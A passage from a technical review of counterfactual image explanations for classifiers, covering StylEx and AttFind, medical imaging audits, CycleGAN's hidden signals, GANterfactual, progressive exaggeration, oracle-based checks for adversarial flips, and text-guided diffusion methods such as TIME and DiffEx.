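Here $C_k$ is the probability of class $k$. Suppose the classifier gives a retinal photograph a 0.90 probability of macular edema. The loss is 0 if the rebuilt photograph also gets 0.90, about 0.01 if it gets 0.85, and 0.51 if it gets 0.50.

This term matters most for small details. A few exudates cover so few pixels that the generator could leave them out with little increase in the reconstruction loss. But if leaving them out lowers the classifier's output, the classifier loss rises. The drawback is that the classifier influences how the generator used to examine it is trained.

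### The AttFind search

Once StylEx has finished training, AttFind looks for attributes that move images towards a chosen class, say "dog":

1. Collect images that the classifier does not assign to "dog".
2. For each image and each style coordinate, generate one picture with the coordinate shifted up and one with it shifted down. Run the classifier on both and record how much its score for "dog" changes.
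3. Average the changes over the images. If a coordinate raises the average score in both directions, discard it as inconsistent.
4. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase. This is the next attribute on the list.
5. Remove every image for which this one shift raised the score by more than a set threshold. The attribute is enough to explain those images.
6. Repeat with the remaining images and coordinates until no images are left or the list is long enough.

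The score is the logit, the number that the classifier converts into a probability. Logits still change visibly when the probability is already close to 0 or 1.

The average in step 3 resembles the causal concept effect, except that the intervention changes an unnamed coordinate. Step 5 makes the list more varied. Once a coordinate for eyeglasses has explained most of the images, a second one that affects the same images can explain few of those that remain. Later attributes are therefore the ones with the largest effect on the images still unexplained, and may have a smaller effect across the whole dataset than some coordinates left off the list.

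For a single image, Lang and colleagues offer two ways to choose among the listed attributes. One ranks them by how much each one alone changes the classifier's output for that image. The other adds attributes one at a time, choosing whichever helps most at each step, until the classifier's decision flips. In one example, three changes to a diseased leaf each had a small effect, but together they led the classifier to classify it as healthy.

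### How many decisions the attributes flip

Lang and colleagues measured flip rates on 1,000 random images for each of six classifiers, changing up to ten attributes per image. All the classifiers used MobileNet, a compact image network, and were at least 95% accurate. The team also tested two baselines on a generator trained without the classifier. One used AttFind, and the other used an older method that selects the coordinates whose values differ most between the two classes.

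| Classifier | Older selection, no classifier in training | AttFind, no classifier in training | AttFind, classifier in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macular edema | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Age (faces) | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Gender (faces) | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

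The first two columns differ only in how the coordinates were chosen, so the large improvement on faces is due to AttFind. Training with the classifier added almost nothing there, probably because any good generator of faces has to draw beards, wrinkles and eyeglasses anyway. It made a large difference for leaves and retinas, where the signs of disease are small. The result for retinas was 0% without the classifier because the generator produced only images that the classifier labeled healthy, so there were no signs of disease for AttFind to find.

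Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes rarely flipped the classifier's decision, but changing 40 flipped it for 94% of the images. Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022) found in their replication, *[Re] Explaining in Style*, that image quality fell as they changed more attributes. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Some decisions may therefore have flipped because the images no longer resembled the classifier's training images.

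Van der Vleuten and colleagues had to write their own training code because Google had released none. They trained StylEx on three datasets at low resolution and found that the attributes could still flip decisions, though the poorer images make their figures hard to compare with the originals. In a separate replication, van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, loaded Google's only published model, for perceived age, into their own version of the program. They recovered the same top four attributes: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, eyeglasses and white hair. This confirms the search but doesn't test whether a newly trained StylEx would arrive at the same attributes. Their own training runs, on small images of the digits 8 and 9, sometimes failed to converge, and they ran out of time to test the effect of including the classifier.

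### Whether people recognise the attributes

To test whether the attributes make sense to people, Lang and colleagues showed participants two animations of the same attribute changing on different images, then asked which of two further animations showed that attribute. Guessing would give 50%. For the top six attributes of each classifier, participants chose correctly 98.3% of the time for age (85% with coordinates from the older selection method), 96% for gender (78.3%), 93.3% for cats and dogs (65%) and 91.6% for leaves (91%). Although the older method did nearly as well on leaves, the attributes it found there had little effect on the classifier.

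Van de Geijn and colleagues repeated the test with 30 people and got 97.8% for age and 94% for gender. They took the age animations from Google's own supplement, so the age result is better evidence of how people read the animations than of how well the method works when someone else applies it.

Other participants in the original study described the most prominent change in one to four words. For all but one of the StylEx coordinates, all the descriptions of a coordinate shared a word, compared with fewer than half of the coordinates from the older method. The agreement could still be loose, as examples in the supplement to *Explaining in Style* show. All six people who saw one attribute mentioned glasses, but they described the glasses as becoming narrow, bigger or smaller, while the researchers' label was "Add/Remove Glasses". The animations run back and forth, which may explain part of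 the disagreement.

When van de Geijn and colleagues repeated the naming task, at least 90% of people used the same word for the mustache, the glasses and the eyebrows. People agreed much less about a change in skin colour, for which 37% wrote "bright", 30% "skin" and 27% "light". This change is probably the attribute that the StylEx team named "skin pigmentation" and listed first for the age classifier. The dermatologists in the skin-cancer audit faced the same ambiguity between darker skin and dimmer light.

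### What experts made of the attributes in medical images

Most participants can recognise glasses, but medical images require specialists to interpret. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (eBioMedicine, 2024), Lang and a new group of colleagues applied StylEx to eight classifiers of retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays.

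The researchers replaced AttFind's repeated selection with a filter. The generator had 5,952 style coordinates, and they dropped the first 2,048 because these tended to make coarse, unrealistic changes. They shifted each remaining coordinate up and down by four standard deviations on 1,000 images, producing about 7.8 million images per classifier. A coordinate passed if it changed the predicted probability by more than 0.15, in a consistent direction, in a large enough share of images, usually about 10% in both classes or 20% in one. They tuned this cut-off by hand to leave roughly ten attributes per classifier.

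*CheXplaining in Style* (2022) describes EigenFind, which shortens the search by looking at only eight directions in the generator's space instead of every coordinate. On chest X-rays, it produced results comparable to AttFind's in considerably less time, and radiologists could spot most of the main features of each disease in the pictures.

Across the eight classifiers, 42 attributes passed the filter. The study's panel of experts discussed 15 of them, looking at five animated examples of each. The table gives one attribute for each classifier.

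| Prediction (image) | AUC | Change that raises the output | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract (eye) | 0.87 | spokes in the lens | known sign |
| High blood pressure (retina) | 0.78 | narrower arteries | known sign |
| Smoking (retina) | 0.71 | wider veins | known association |
| Abnormality (chest X-ray) | 0.97 | enlarged left ventricle | known sign |
| High blood sugar (eye) | 0.70 | paler eyelid margin | perhaps a gland disease linked to diabetes |
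| Male sex (retina) | 0.94 | more visible vessels behind the retina | opposite of earlier research, perhaps due to the dataset |
| Low haemoglobin (eye) | 0.79 | thicker eyeliner | confounding by sex and age |
| Black race (chest X-ray) | 0.96 | lower collarbones | probably confounding by the patient's position |

The known signs serve as a check on the method, which would deserve little trust if it missed the spokes of a cataract. Results like the pale eyelid margin could lead to new medical research, but this one comes from one of the weakest classifiers, with an AUC of only 0.70. Lang and colleagues aimed to explain classifiers with an AUC of about 0.8 or more.

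To detect confounding, they trained most of the classifiers to predict age and sex alongside the main target, then checked whether an attribute changed those predictions too. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of both low haemoglobin and being female. Women have lower haemoglobin on average and wear eyeliner more often, so the classifier seems to have used make-up as a sign of sex.

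The direction of an effect could also point to a problem in the data. A thicker pale ring at the edge of the cornea lowered the prediction of high blood sugar. The clinicians had expected it to raise the prediction, because both the ring and high blood sugar become more common with age. However, the photographs came from a screening programme for people with diabetes that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained tended to be healthier. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age supported this explanation.

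The explanation for the collarbones is less complete. Collarbones usually appear higher in bedside X-rays, in which the beam enters from the front. In this dataset, 76% of the images of White patients were taken this way, compared with 69% of those of Black patients, which fits the attribute's link between higher collarbones and White patients. But the beam's direction alone would separate images of Black patients from the rest with an AUC of only about 0.53, so it can't explain much of the classifier's AUC of 0.96.

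Even the description of an attribute can be wrong. According to the study's results section, darker, overexposed X-rays raise the abnormality classifier's output, but according to its abstract, underexposure does.

One expert in each field chose the 15 attributes from the 42 in advance, favouring changes that were clear, physiologically plausible and different from one another. This saved the panel's time but biased the selection against unfamiliar features, which an automatic search is best placed to find. Lang and colleagues also report attributes that experts could see changing but could not describe or explain.

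Each medical generator for StylEx took eight days to train on four of Google's TPU chips. The method suits standardised images, such as X-rays and retinal photographs, but can work poorly on varied ones, such as ordinary photographs of skin conditions. Newer methods, including DiffEx, use diffusion models instead. The user study in *Explaining in Diffusion* (2025) compared DiffEx with StylEx.

### Whether a coordinate has one meaning

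Neither test with participants could show that a coordinate changes only one thing. Suppose a coordinate always both adds lipstick and smooths the skin. People could match its animations as easily as if it added only lipstick. In the naming task they would probably write "lipstick", since the instructions asked for the single most prominent change. If the classifier responded only to the smooth skin, the explanation would name the wrong feature, and high scores on both tests would not reveal the mistake.

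One property can also be spread over several coordinates. The top four attributes for macular edema include both "exudates" and "clustered exudates", and the list for age separates white hair from white facial hair. How finely the list divides the features therefore depends on how the generator's coordinates are arranged. Shapley values for these attributes would have the same problem as those for duplicate features.

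### Whether an attribute is missing

The search can find only features that the generator can produce, and it tests one coordinate at a time. If a classifier reacts only when two properties change together, changing either coordinate alone will have no effect, and the search will miss both. Combining attributes for a single image doesn't help, because that step chooses only from attributes already found.

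Discarding inconsistent coordinates can also remove real features. If a classifier associates cats with medium-sized pupils, both larger and smaller pupils will raise its score for "dog", and AttFind will drop pupil size. Lang and colleagues discard such coordinates because they often produce unrealistic pictures on which the classifier is unreliable, but the rule doesn't separate those coordinates from real features. In the medical study, dropping the first 2,048 coordinates similarly risked removing properties that affect the whole image, such as posture.

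A low flip rate, such as the 25% for cats and dogs, suggests that the list of attributes is incomplete. A high rate, such as the 100% for macular edema, is less informative. It means that the attributes found are enough to change the decision, but the classifier could still be using others. The top four attributes for macular edema don't include the brightening of the fovea that Narayanaswamy and colleagues found. The method may not have missed it, because this classifier may have learnt from experts' grading of photographs instead of OCT scans, which would have given it less reason to use the fovea.

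As with the skin audit, a more direct test is to predict the classifier's output on real images from the attributes. StylEx's encoder and generator supply a number for each attribute, but these numbers are computed partly from $C(x)$, so they could predict the output well even if the visible properties did not. A fair test would need measurements from the images themselves, like the colour averages around the fovea.

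## Should the classifier take part in training the translator?

StylEx uses the classifier under study to train its generator, which raised the flip rate on retinal photographs from 0% to 100%. The macular edema study deliberately left its classifier out of the translator's training. A translator trained this way learns how two classes differ in the data, but the classifier may not use many of those differences. Including the classifier teaches the translator to change the classifier's output, but the changes may be patterns that no person can see or name.

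In joint training, the fixed classifier runs on each generated picture, and the gradient of its output is used to update the generator's weights so that the output moves closer to a target. Attackers use the same gradients to make adversarial examples, so the worry that the generator will add invisible patterns is serious. Joint training also can't use classifiers that people can only query, because it needs their gradients, although papers on joint training often describe the classifier as a black box.

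### Information hidden in the translated picture

Keeping the classifier out of training removes the direct reward for invisible patterns, but a translator can still produce them for another reason. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. When they translated a photograph into a map and back, the reconstructed photograph contained details that seemed absent from the map. For example, black dots on a white roof became solid grey on the map but reappeared precisely in the reconstruction. Strong contrast enhancement revealed faint, fine-grained variation in parts of the map that looked empty.

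The cycle-consistency loss causes this. Many photographs match the same map, since a map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, but the loss still requires the original photograph to be reconstructed exactly. If the generator drew the missing details visibly, the discriminator would recognise the map as fake. The generator therefore learns to store them in a pattern too faint to notice.

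Chu and colleagues measured how fragile this pattern is. If $G$ turns photographs into maps and $F$ turns maps into photographs, then

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\lVert F(G(x) + z) - F(G(x)) \rVert_1\big]$$

is the average change in the reconstructed photograph when someone adds noise $z$ to the map. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 brought $V$ close to its maximum, and JPEG compression of the map destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect, so most of the hidden information was in the finest detail. Chu and colleagues could also make $F$ produce a photograph of their choice by adding a faint signal to almost any map, which amounts to an adversarial attack on $F$. The signal needed for this became weaker as training went on.

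No classifier took part in this training. A CycleGAN that turns a diseased retina into a healthy one may therefore leave a faint record of the disease in the translated picture, which it uses to reconstruct the original. If a classifier responds to fine patterns, its output could then stay the same, or change for a reason nobody can see. It is unclear how often this happens, because Chu and colleagues didn't test a classifier, and they attribute the effect to the difference in complexity between photographs and maps, whereas two sets of medical images are much more alike. A simple check would be to compress the translated pictures slightly and run the classifier again. If the effect on the classifier disappears, it probably came from a faint pattern, though compression can also erase small but real signs of disease.

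### Adding the classifier to CycleGAN

The objection to separate training holds even for a classifier that never makes a mistake. Mertes and colleagues point out that some of the features that define a class may be redundant. If two signs of a disease always occur together, a classifier can be right every time while using only one of them, but a CycleGAN will change both.

Their method, GANterfactual, keeps CycleGAN's two generators and adds a loss term for the classifier. Let $C(x)$ be the pair of probabilities that the classifier gives to "normal" and "pneumonia". If $G$ turns normal chest X-rays into ones with pneumonia and $F$ does the reverse, the new term is

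$$\mathcal{L}_{counter} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\lVert C(G(x)) - (0, 1) \rVert_2^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\lVert C(F(y)) - (1, 0) \rVert_2^2\big]$$

where the bars with the small 2s denote the sum of squared differences. If a translated normal X-ray gets a 0.3 probability of pneumonia, the pair is (0.7, 0.3) and the first part of the loss is 0.98. At a probability of 0.9, it falls to 0.02. The full loss is CycleGAN's loss plus this term and an identity term, which penalises a generator for altering an image that already belongs to its target class.

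Mertes and colleagues set the targets at 0 and 1, rather than just past the decision boundary at 0.49 and 0.51, because they wanted changes that lay people could see. The pictures therefore show what would make the classifier nearly certain of the other answer, which may be more than is needed to flip the decision.

The test used 2,972 X-rays and a classifier with 91.7% accuracy. The accuracy was deliberately left at that level because an explanation should also cover a classifier's mistakes. The table shows the flip rates.

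| X-rays labelled as | Plain CycleGAN | GANterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 34.58% | 99.77% |
| Pneumonia | 42.43% | 87.19% |
| All | 37.75% | 94.68% |

GANterfactual almost always succeeded in adding pneumonia but failed to remove it from about one X-ray in eight. This may be because a single new cloudy patch can be enough for a diagnosis, while a healthy result requires clearing every patch.

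The low rates for plain CycleGAN show that learning the difference between two classes may not be enough to change a classifier's prediction. But in the COVID-19 study, the networks reliably assigned X-rays translated by a plain CycleGAN to the new class, perhaps because the two sources of images differed in so many ways.

### A learned change for each class

Zhao (2020), in *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations*, builds on StarGAN instead of CycleGAN, so a single generator can handle more than two classes. In this method, called FRACE, the generator outputs a change to be added to the input instead of a complete picture. For an image $x$ and a requested class $y^c$, the new image is

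$$x^c = x + G(x, y^c)$$

Zhao keeps StarGAN's three loss terms and adds two more:

$$\mathcal{L}_{exp} = -\log H(y^c \mid x^c) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{per} = \lVert G(x, y^c) \rVert_1 + \lVert G(x^c, y) \rVert_1$$

Here $H(y^c \mid x^c)$ is the probability that the explained classifier assigns to the requested class, and $y$ is the original class. The explanation loss $\mathcal{L}_{exp}$ falls as this probability rises. The perturbation loss $\mathcal{L}_{per}$ keeps the changes small in both directions.

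The learned change is the explanation, with red marking what to erase and blue what to add. To turn a handwritten 7 into a 4, FRACE erases the top bar and adds a vertical stroke on the left. FRACE needs only one pass through the generator, so it produces about 201 images per second. Zhao measured 6 per second for a method that searches for regions to swap between images, 63 for one that optimises each image separately and 85 for one that highlights the distinguishing regions. These figures exclude GAN training time.

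FRACE gave sensible results on handwritten digits, letters and ten similar Chinese characters. It did worse on bird species, which Zhao attributes to the general difficulty of translating between many classes of natural images. This is a considerable limitation, because strokes on a plain background are much easier to edit than feathers.

Zhao also considered whether the explanation loss would produce adversarial examples and reports that it didn't, but gives no test of this. One suggested reason is that the generator has to produce natural-looking images. The perturbation loss doesn't prevent adversarial changes, because they are small too. StarGAN's own class term may help, since it uses a separate predictor trained on the dataset's labels, and a change would have to work on both networks. But that term also brings back the problem of separate training, because it rewards changes that fit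 the labels whether or not the explained classifier uses them.

### A series instead of a single flip

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, train a generator to produce a series of images for which the classifier's output rises in steps. The series shows how the classifier responds to intermediate changes, which a single flipped image doesn't. DeGrave and colleagues later adapted this method for their skin-cancer audit. If the classifier gives a face a 0.2 probability of smiling and the requested increase is 0.3, the new image should get 0.5. As in the audit, the loss has terms for realism, a match with the requested output and faithful reconstruction. But the audit's red-dot test showed that training with the original discriminator can lead the generator to change features that the classifier doesn't use, so joint training doesn't guarantee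 that every visible change affects the classifier's output.

Singla and colleagues tested the method on faces and chest X-rays. The requested and actual outputs matched almost perfectly for young and old faces, but less closely for smiling and for enlarged hearts. A face-recognition network classified 85% of the smile edits and 72% of the age edits as the same person. In the X-rays, the generator kept the size and shape of the lungs but reproduced finer details, such as the shape of the collarbones, less accurately. The heart grew as the requested output rose, which fits the definition of the disease, although the loss contained no measurement of the heart.

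Another test used a classifier with a known bias. Singla and colleagues trained one smile classifier on photographs in which every smiling person was a man and another on photographs balanced by gender. When they requested a face without a smile, the apparent gender changed in 35% of the images for the biased classifier and 8% for the balanced one. When they requested a smile, the figures were 12% and 7%. Singla and colleagues note that a GAN trained on biased data will reproduce the bias, so this comparison reveals the classifier's bias only if the generator's training images were balanced.

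Raters mostly missed the change of gender in the biased classifier's pictures. When asked whether the pictures showed a change in "smile" or in "smile and gender", they chose the second only 12.5% of the time. Comparing the two classifiers' pictures of the same face made the bias much easier to see, but someone checking a real classifier wouldn't have an unbiased version to compare it with.

Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, developed the method further for chest X-rays. A pacemaker covers so few pixels that a generator can leave it out with little penalty, and the picture then seems to show a different patient. Their new reconstruction loss measures errors separately in each anatomical region and adds a penalty if an object detector no longer finds the device. The share of pictures that kept a pacemaker rose from 40% to 52%, and the share that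 kept other hardware from 32% to 63%.

They compared their method with CycleGAN and with xGEM, an older method based on a variational autoencoder. They counted a picture as a success only if the classifier's probability changed by more than 0.8, which is stricter than requiring the predicted class to flip.

| Condition | Progressive exaggeration | xGEM | CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 91% | 91% | 43% |
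| Fluid around the lungs | 97% | 97% | 49% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 98% | 66% | 57% |

xGEM did as well as progressive exaggeration on two of the three conditions, even though its pictures were much less realistic, with Fréchet inception distances 2.3 to 3 times as large. CycleGAN's pictures were the most realistic of all, but some were nearly identical to the originals, so they explained nothing. A good score for either realism or success in changing the output can therefore go with a poor explanation.

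A more informative measurement is the heart's width relative to the chest's, which is more than half in people with an enlarged heart. This ratio rose when Singla and colleagues requested images with a higher classifier output for the condition, and fell when they requested a lower one, so the change in output came with the expected visible change. However, the network that outlined the heart for this measurement had also supplied the anatomical regions for the generator's training, which weakens this evidence.

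### What a high flip rate proves

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) still describes the flip rate as a common measure of whether counterfactual images are valid. A flip proves that something in the new picture changed the classifier's decision, but that may have been an adversarial pattern rather than the visible change. The flip rate is even less informative for joint training, where the loss rewards flips. GANterfactual's flip rate of 94.68% shows that its training succeeded, but Mertes and colleagues acknowledge that this test doesn't assess the quality of the explanations, which they evaluated in a separate user study.

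One way to look for adversarial patterns is to run a second classifier on the changed images, because such patterns often work only on the network that produced them. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, call the second classifier an oracle and record how often it agrees with the first. On a version of CelebA, a method that searches for small changes to each image flipped 81% of decisions, but the oracle agreed on only 33% of the flipped images. A method built on a generative model flipped 99% of decisions, and the oracle agreed on 90% of the flipped images.

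Measuring the size of the change doesn't solve the problem. In one example, an image that still looked like a 7 scored about ten times better on distance than one that had become a 9.

Realistic pictures can be adversarial too, which weakens Zhao's argument. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, explain that a classifier's output can vary erratically even among realistic images. They tested several methods that follow the classifier's gradient while using a diffusion model to keep the pictures realistic. As a check, they trained a copy of the classifier from different random weights to imitate the original's outputs, then counted how many of the pictures that flipped the original's prediction also flipped the copy's.

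A method called DiME flipped every decision of an ordinary smile classifier, and 91% of the flips held in the copy. Bender and colleagues then added a mark like a copyright tag to the photographs, more often to those with smiles, and trained a new classifier. DiME still flipped 88.5% of decisions, but only 12.4% of those flips held, or about 11% of all attempts. A method that passes the check for one classifier can fail badly for another, so researchers need to repeat the check for each classifier they explain.

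Bender and colleagues' own method flipped 94% of decisions on the marked photographs, and every flip held. The method follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier instead of the original's, which makes it less likely to exploit small irregularities. But the test may favour this method, since the method searches with one copy and the test uses another.

### Choosing the second classifier

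The result of such a check depends on the second classifier. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same set of altered digits twice, with oracles trained on pixel values in two different ranges. For one method, agreement was 73% with one oracle and 48% with the other. The same method scored best with both oracles, so these scores are more useful for comparing methods than as absolute measures. Using several classifiers reduces dependence on any one, and *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) uses a committee trained on the same data as the explained classifier. A network that predicts a number instead of a class has no decision to flip, so *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) measures how far the explained network's predictions differ from those of a second network with the same architecture.

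Two classifiers can disagree about a change that isn't adversarial. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies on the side marker in an X-ray, and a second classifier, trained at other hospitals, doesn't. A translator that alters the marker will change only the first classifier's prediction, even though someone checking that classifier needs to know about the marker. A copy trained to imitate the first classifier should also respond to the marker, so it is a better choice for the comparison. Even then, agreement doesn't prove that a change isn't adversarial, because some adversarial changes work on several networks, as Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge.

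Other classifiers can also show what else the translation changed. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) edited chest X-rays to look as if the beam had come from the opposite direction, then ran a separate classifier for each recorded property. With their method, the edited images matched the requested direction 99.6% of the time and the patient's original sex 94.8% of the time, but the original finding on fluid around the lungs only 72.6% of the time. Errors by the checking classifier may explain part of that shortfall, but measuring only the flip rate for beam direction would have missed it entirely.

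A dataset for which the correct explanation is known allows a stricter test. Hvilshøj and colleagues used handwritten digits with random labels, where only a strip of ten pixels in the top left corner indicated the label. A correct explanation should therefore change only the strip. The method built on a generative model did this, while two methods that use gradients to search for changes also altered the digits.

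The evidence favours joint training combined with such checks for explaining a particular classifier, because a separately trained CycleGAN often failed to change the classifier's output at all on chest X-rays. Separate training makes more sense for finding unknown signs of disease in the data. The macular edema study avoided adversarial patterns by measuring the suspected sign in real photographs, and researchers could also do this after joint training.

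### When the translator is the classifier

The choice between separate and joint training disappears if the translator does the classifying itself. Bowen and Wilson (2024), in *Image class translation*, translate each image into every possible class, including its own, and measure how much it has to change. An image that already belongs to a class should need little alteration to fit it. For a photograph $x$ of a skin growth, one generator produces a benign version $G_1(x)$ and another a malignant version $G_2(x)$. The translation distances are the average pixel differences

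$$d_1 = \lVert x - G_1(x) \rVert_1 \qquad d_2 = \lVert x - G_2(x) \rVert_1$$

A simple classifier then predicts the diagnosis from these two numbers alone. Bowen and Wilson trained a CycleGAN on 1,614 benign growths and 453 melanomas and tested it on 517 other images. They report 80% accuracy in the abstract but an AUC of 0.80 in the results. A conventional network, whose classifier used about 62,000 features, reached 0.85.

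With StarGAN as the translator, choosing the class with the smallest translation distance classified bone marrow cells more accurately than the conventional network did. Accuracy was 92% against 89% for three cell types, and 90% against 86% for six.

The best CycleGAN for skin growths had no cycle-consistency loss. With that loss, the generators made no meaningful changes, because the loss discouraged them from altering the shape of a growth. An identity loss was still necessary to keep them from changing images that already belonged to the target class. Dropping the cycle loss also removes the reason Chu and colleagues identified for hidden signals, although it leaves fewer constraints to keep the output similar to the original image. Some of the generated pictures contained severe artefacts.

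The translated pictures revealed biases in the data. The benign versions tended to have pinker background skin, while the malignant versions had paler skin, ruler markings and dark corners. Benign growths whose pictures had these malignant-version features were often misclassified as melanoma. The distances also separated growths that a dermatologist had judged harmless by eye from those that needed a biopsy, more clearly than they separated benign growths from malignant ones.

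Comparing distances can also reveal a doubtful prediction. The conventional network misclassified one bone marrow cell with 99.8% confidence. StarGAN made the same mistake, but the distances for the correct and incorrect types were both small, which showed the choice was close.

The distances are easy to understand as features, but they are crude. They measure how much an image changed but not what changed, so someone still has to compare the pictures. They also weight every pixel equally, so a slight shift in background colour can outweigh a small detail that matters for the diagnosis. Because the translator learns only from the labelled images, its distances can't explain the predictions of a classifier that a hospital already uses.

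## Can text-guided editing replace a specially trained translator?

The translators described so far all needed special training. STGAN learnt its 13 attributes from labelled photographs, and StylEx needs a new generator for every classifier. General text-to-image models have already learnt from huge collections of captioned pictures what beards, tractors and dirt roads look like. If such a model could reliably edit a photograph from a written instruction, researchers could test any feature they can put into words, without attribute labels or further training.

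### How a diffusion model edits an image

Most of these general models are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Training mixes an image $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; \epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the step, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ increases, so the image gradually disappears. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$ from the noisy image $x_t$, the step $t$ and a text description $C$ of the image, by minimising $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, C)\rVert^2$. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

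Text-guided editing starts from the photograph with some noise added, but not enough to erase it completely. The noise hides fine detail first, so the overall layout survives and the result resembles the original. Adding more noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the photograph.

Something also has to steer the denoising towards the desired change. One option is the gradient of a classifier's output, which shifts each step towards the target class. The other is text. The network predicts the noise once with the text and once with an empty prompt ($\varnothing$), and the model exaggerates the difference:

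$$\hat\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, C) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)$$

The larger $w$ is, the more strongly the model steers the image to match the text. Calculating this guidance doesn't involve the classifier under study, so the method suits black-box classifiers.

### TIME: learning new words from the classifier's answers

A plain request such as "make this person old" would show what people mean by "old", which may differ from what makes a classifier answer "old". Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore created new words from the classifier's answers. Their method, TIME, uses Stable Diffusion, a general text-to-image model that works on a compressed version of the image. The model itself stays fixed, and only the numbers that represent the new words change:

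1. Learn a context word from all the images in the classifier's training set. Training adjusts the word's numbers until the prompt "A [context] picture" helps Stable Diffusion remove noise from these images. The word then stands for whatever they have in common, such as being close-up portraits.
2. Run the classifier on the same images and sort them by its answers. Learn a class word for each group in the same way, using a prompt that contains both the context word and the class word.
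3. Take the photograph to be explained and run the diffusion process in reverse, with the word for its current class in the prompt. This gives a noisy image from which the model can recover the photograph.
4. Remove the noise again with the word for the other class in the prompt.

The inversion in step 3 was so faithful that many photographs hardly changed in step 4. Jeanneret and colleagues solved this by replacing the empty prompt in the guidance formula with the prompt for the original class:

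$$\hat\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, C_{\text{target}}) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, C_{\text{source}})$$

This pushes the picture towards the new class and away from the old one. If the classifier's prediction doesn't change, TIME repeats the edit with more noise or stronger guidance.

TIME needs only images and the classifier's predictions. Learning the words takes hours, whereas training a generator for earlier methods could take days. TIME then takes at most about 45 seconds per picture, compared with 163 seconds for DiME, the gradient-based method that did badly on photographs with a copyright tag.

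On CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of CelebA, TIME flipped 97.1% of a smile classifier's decisions and 89.9% of an age classifier's. DiME flipped 97.0% of each classifier's decisions. In a separate test on 1,000 faces, TIME's flip rate for smiles fell from 92.9% to 73.9% without the context word, and to 75.9% with the ordinary guidance formula.

The amount of noise mattered even more. When Jeanneret and colleagues raised it from 25 to 35 of the 50 steps, the flip rate rose from 41% to 93%, but the similarity between the original and edited faces fell from 0.86 to 0.67. An edit that flips the classifier's decision may therefore also change much else in the face.

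A face-recognition network matched only 79.3% of TIME's age edits to the original person, compared with 95.0% for DiME. TIME's edits also changed an average of 4.19 facial attributes, twice as many as DiME's. This is probably partly because TIME learns its word for "old" from all the faces that the classifier labels old, so the word can include grey hair, eyeglasses or formal clothes whether or not the classifier relies on them. A CycleGAN trained without the classifier has a similar weakness. Unlike the CycleGAN, TIME sorts the images by the classifier's predictions, so its words can reflect the classifier's mistakes, but they still can't separate the features the classifier relies on from whatever accompanies them.

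TIME did worse with a classifier that decides whether a car should stop or move forward in street scenes from BDD100K. It flipped 81.8% of the classifier's decisions but altered most of each picture. In one example, red lights disappeared and motion blur appeared when the decision changed from "stop" to "forward". Both are plausible cues, but with so many changes, nobody can tell which of them mattered.

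TIME also doesn't describe features in words. Its new "words" are lists of numbers that no one can read, and it produces a single changed image without scores for separate features. A person still has to compare this image with the original and name the differences.

### DiffEx: testing a written list of attributes

DiffEx, first posted in December 2024, comes much closer to supplying features in words. It uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The researchers prompt this model with a few images of the relevant kind, a description of the task and examples of the desired output. The model then generates a hierarchy of attributes, which for faces might run from mouth features to beards to particular beard styles.

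An existing editing tool, LEDITS++, applies each attribute to a set of photographs with the help of Stable Diffusion XL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. The score of an attribute $s$ is the classifier's average output on the edited pictures:

$$f(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C\big(g(x_i, s)\big)$$

Here $g(x_i, s)$ is photograph $x_i$ after the edit and $C$ is the classifier's output for the class of interest. Subtracting the average output on the unedited photographs would give the average effect of the request, which resembles the causal concept effect.

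Testing every attribute and combination would take too many edits, so DiffEx uses a beam search, which follows only the most promising branches of the hierarchy:

1. Score the broad groups at the top, and keep a fixed number of the best ones that exceed a threshold.
2. Add the more specific attributes below each of these groups and score the results.
3. Keep an addition only if it scores higher than the request it extends.
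4. Continue down the hierarchy until no addition improves the score.

This saves time but can miss features. It is unclear what picture a request for "mouth features" should produce, but if that request scores poorly, the search never tests the more specific features under it, such as beards. The search can also miss styles of beard if one raises the classifier's output and another lowers it, because a general request for a beard may then have little effect.

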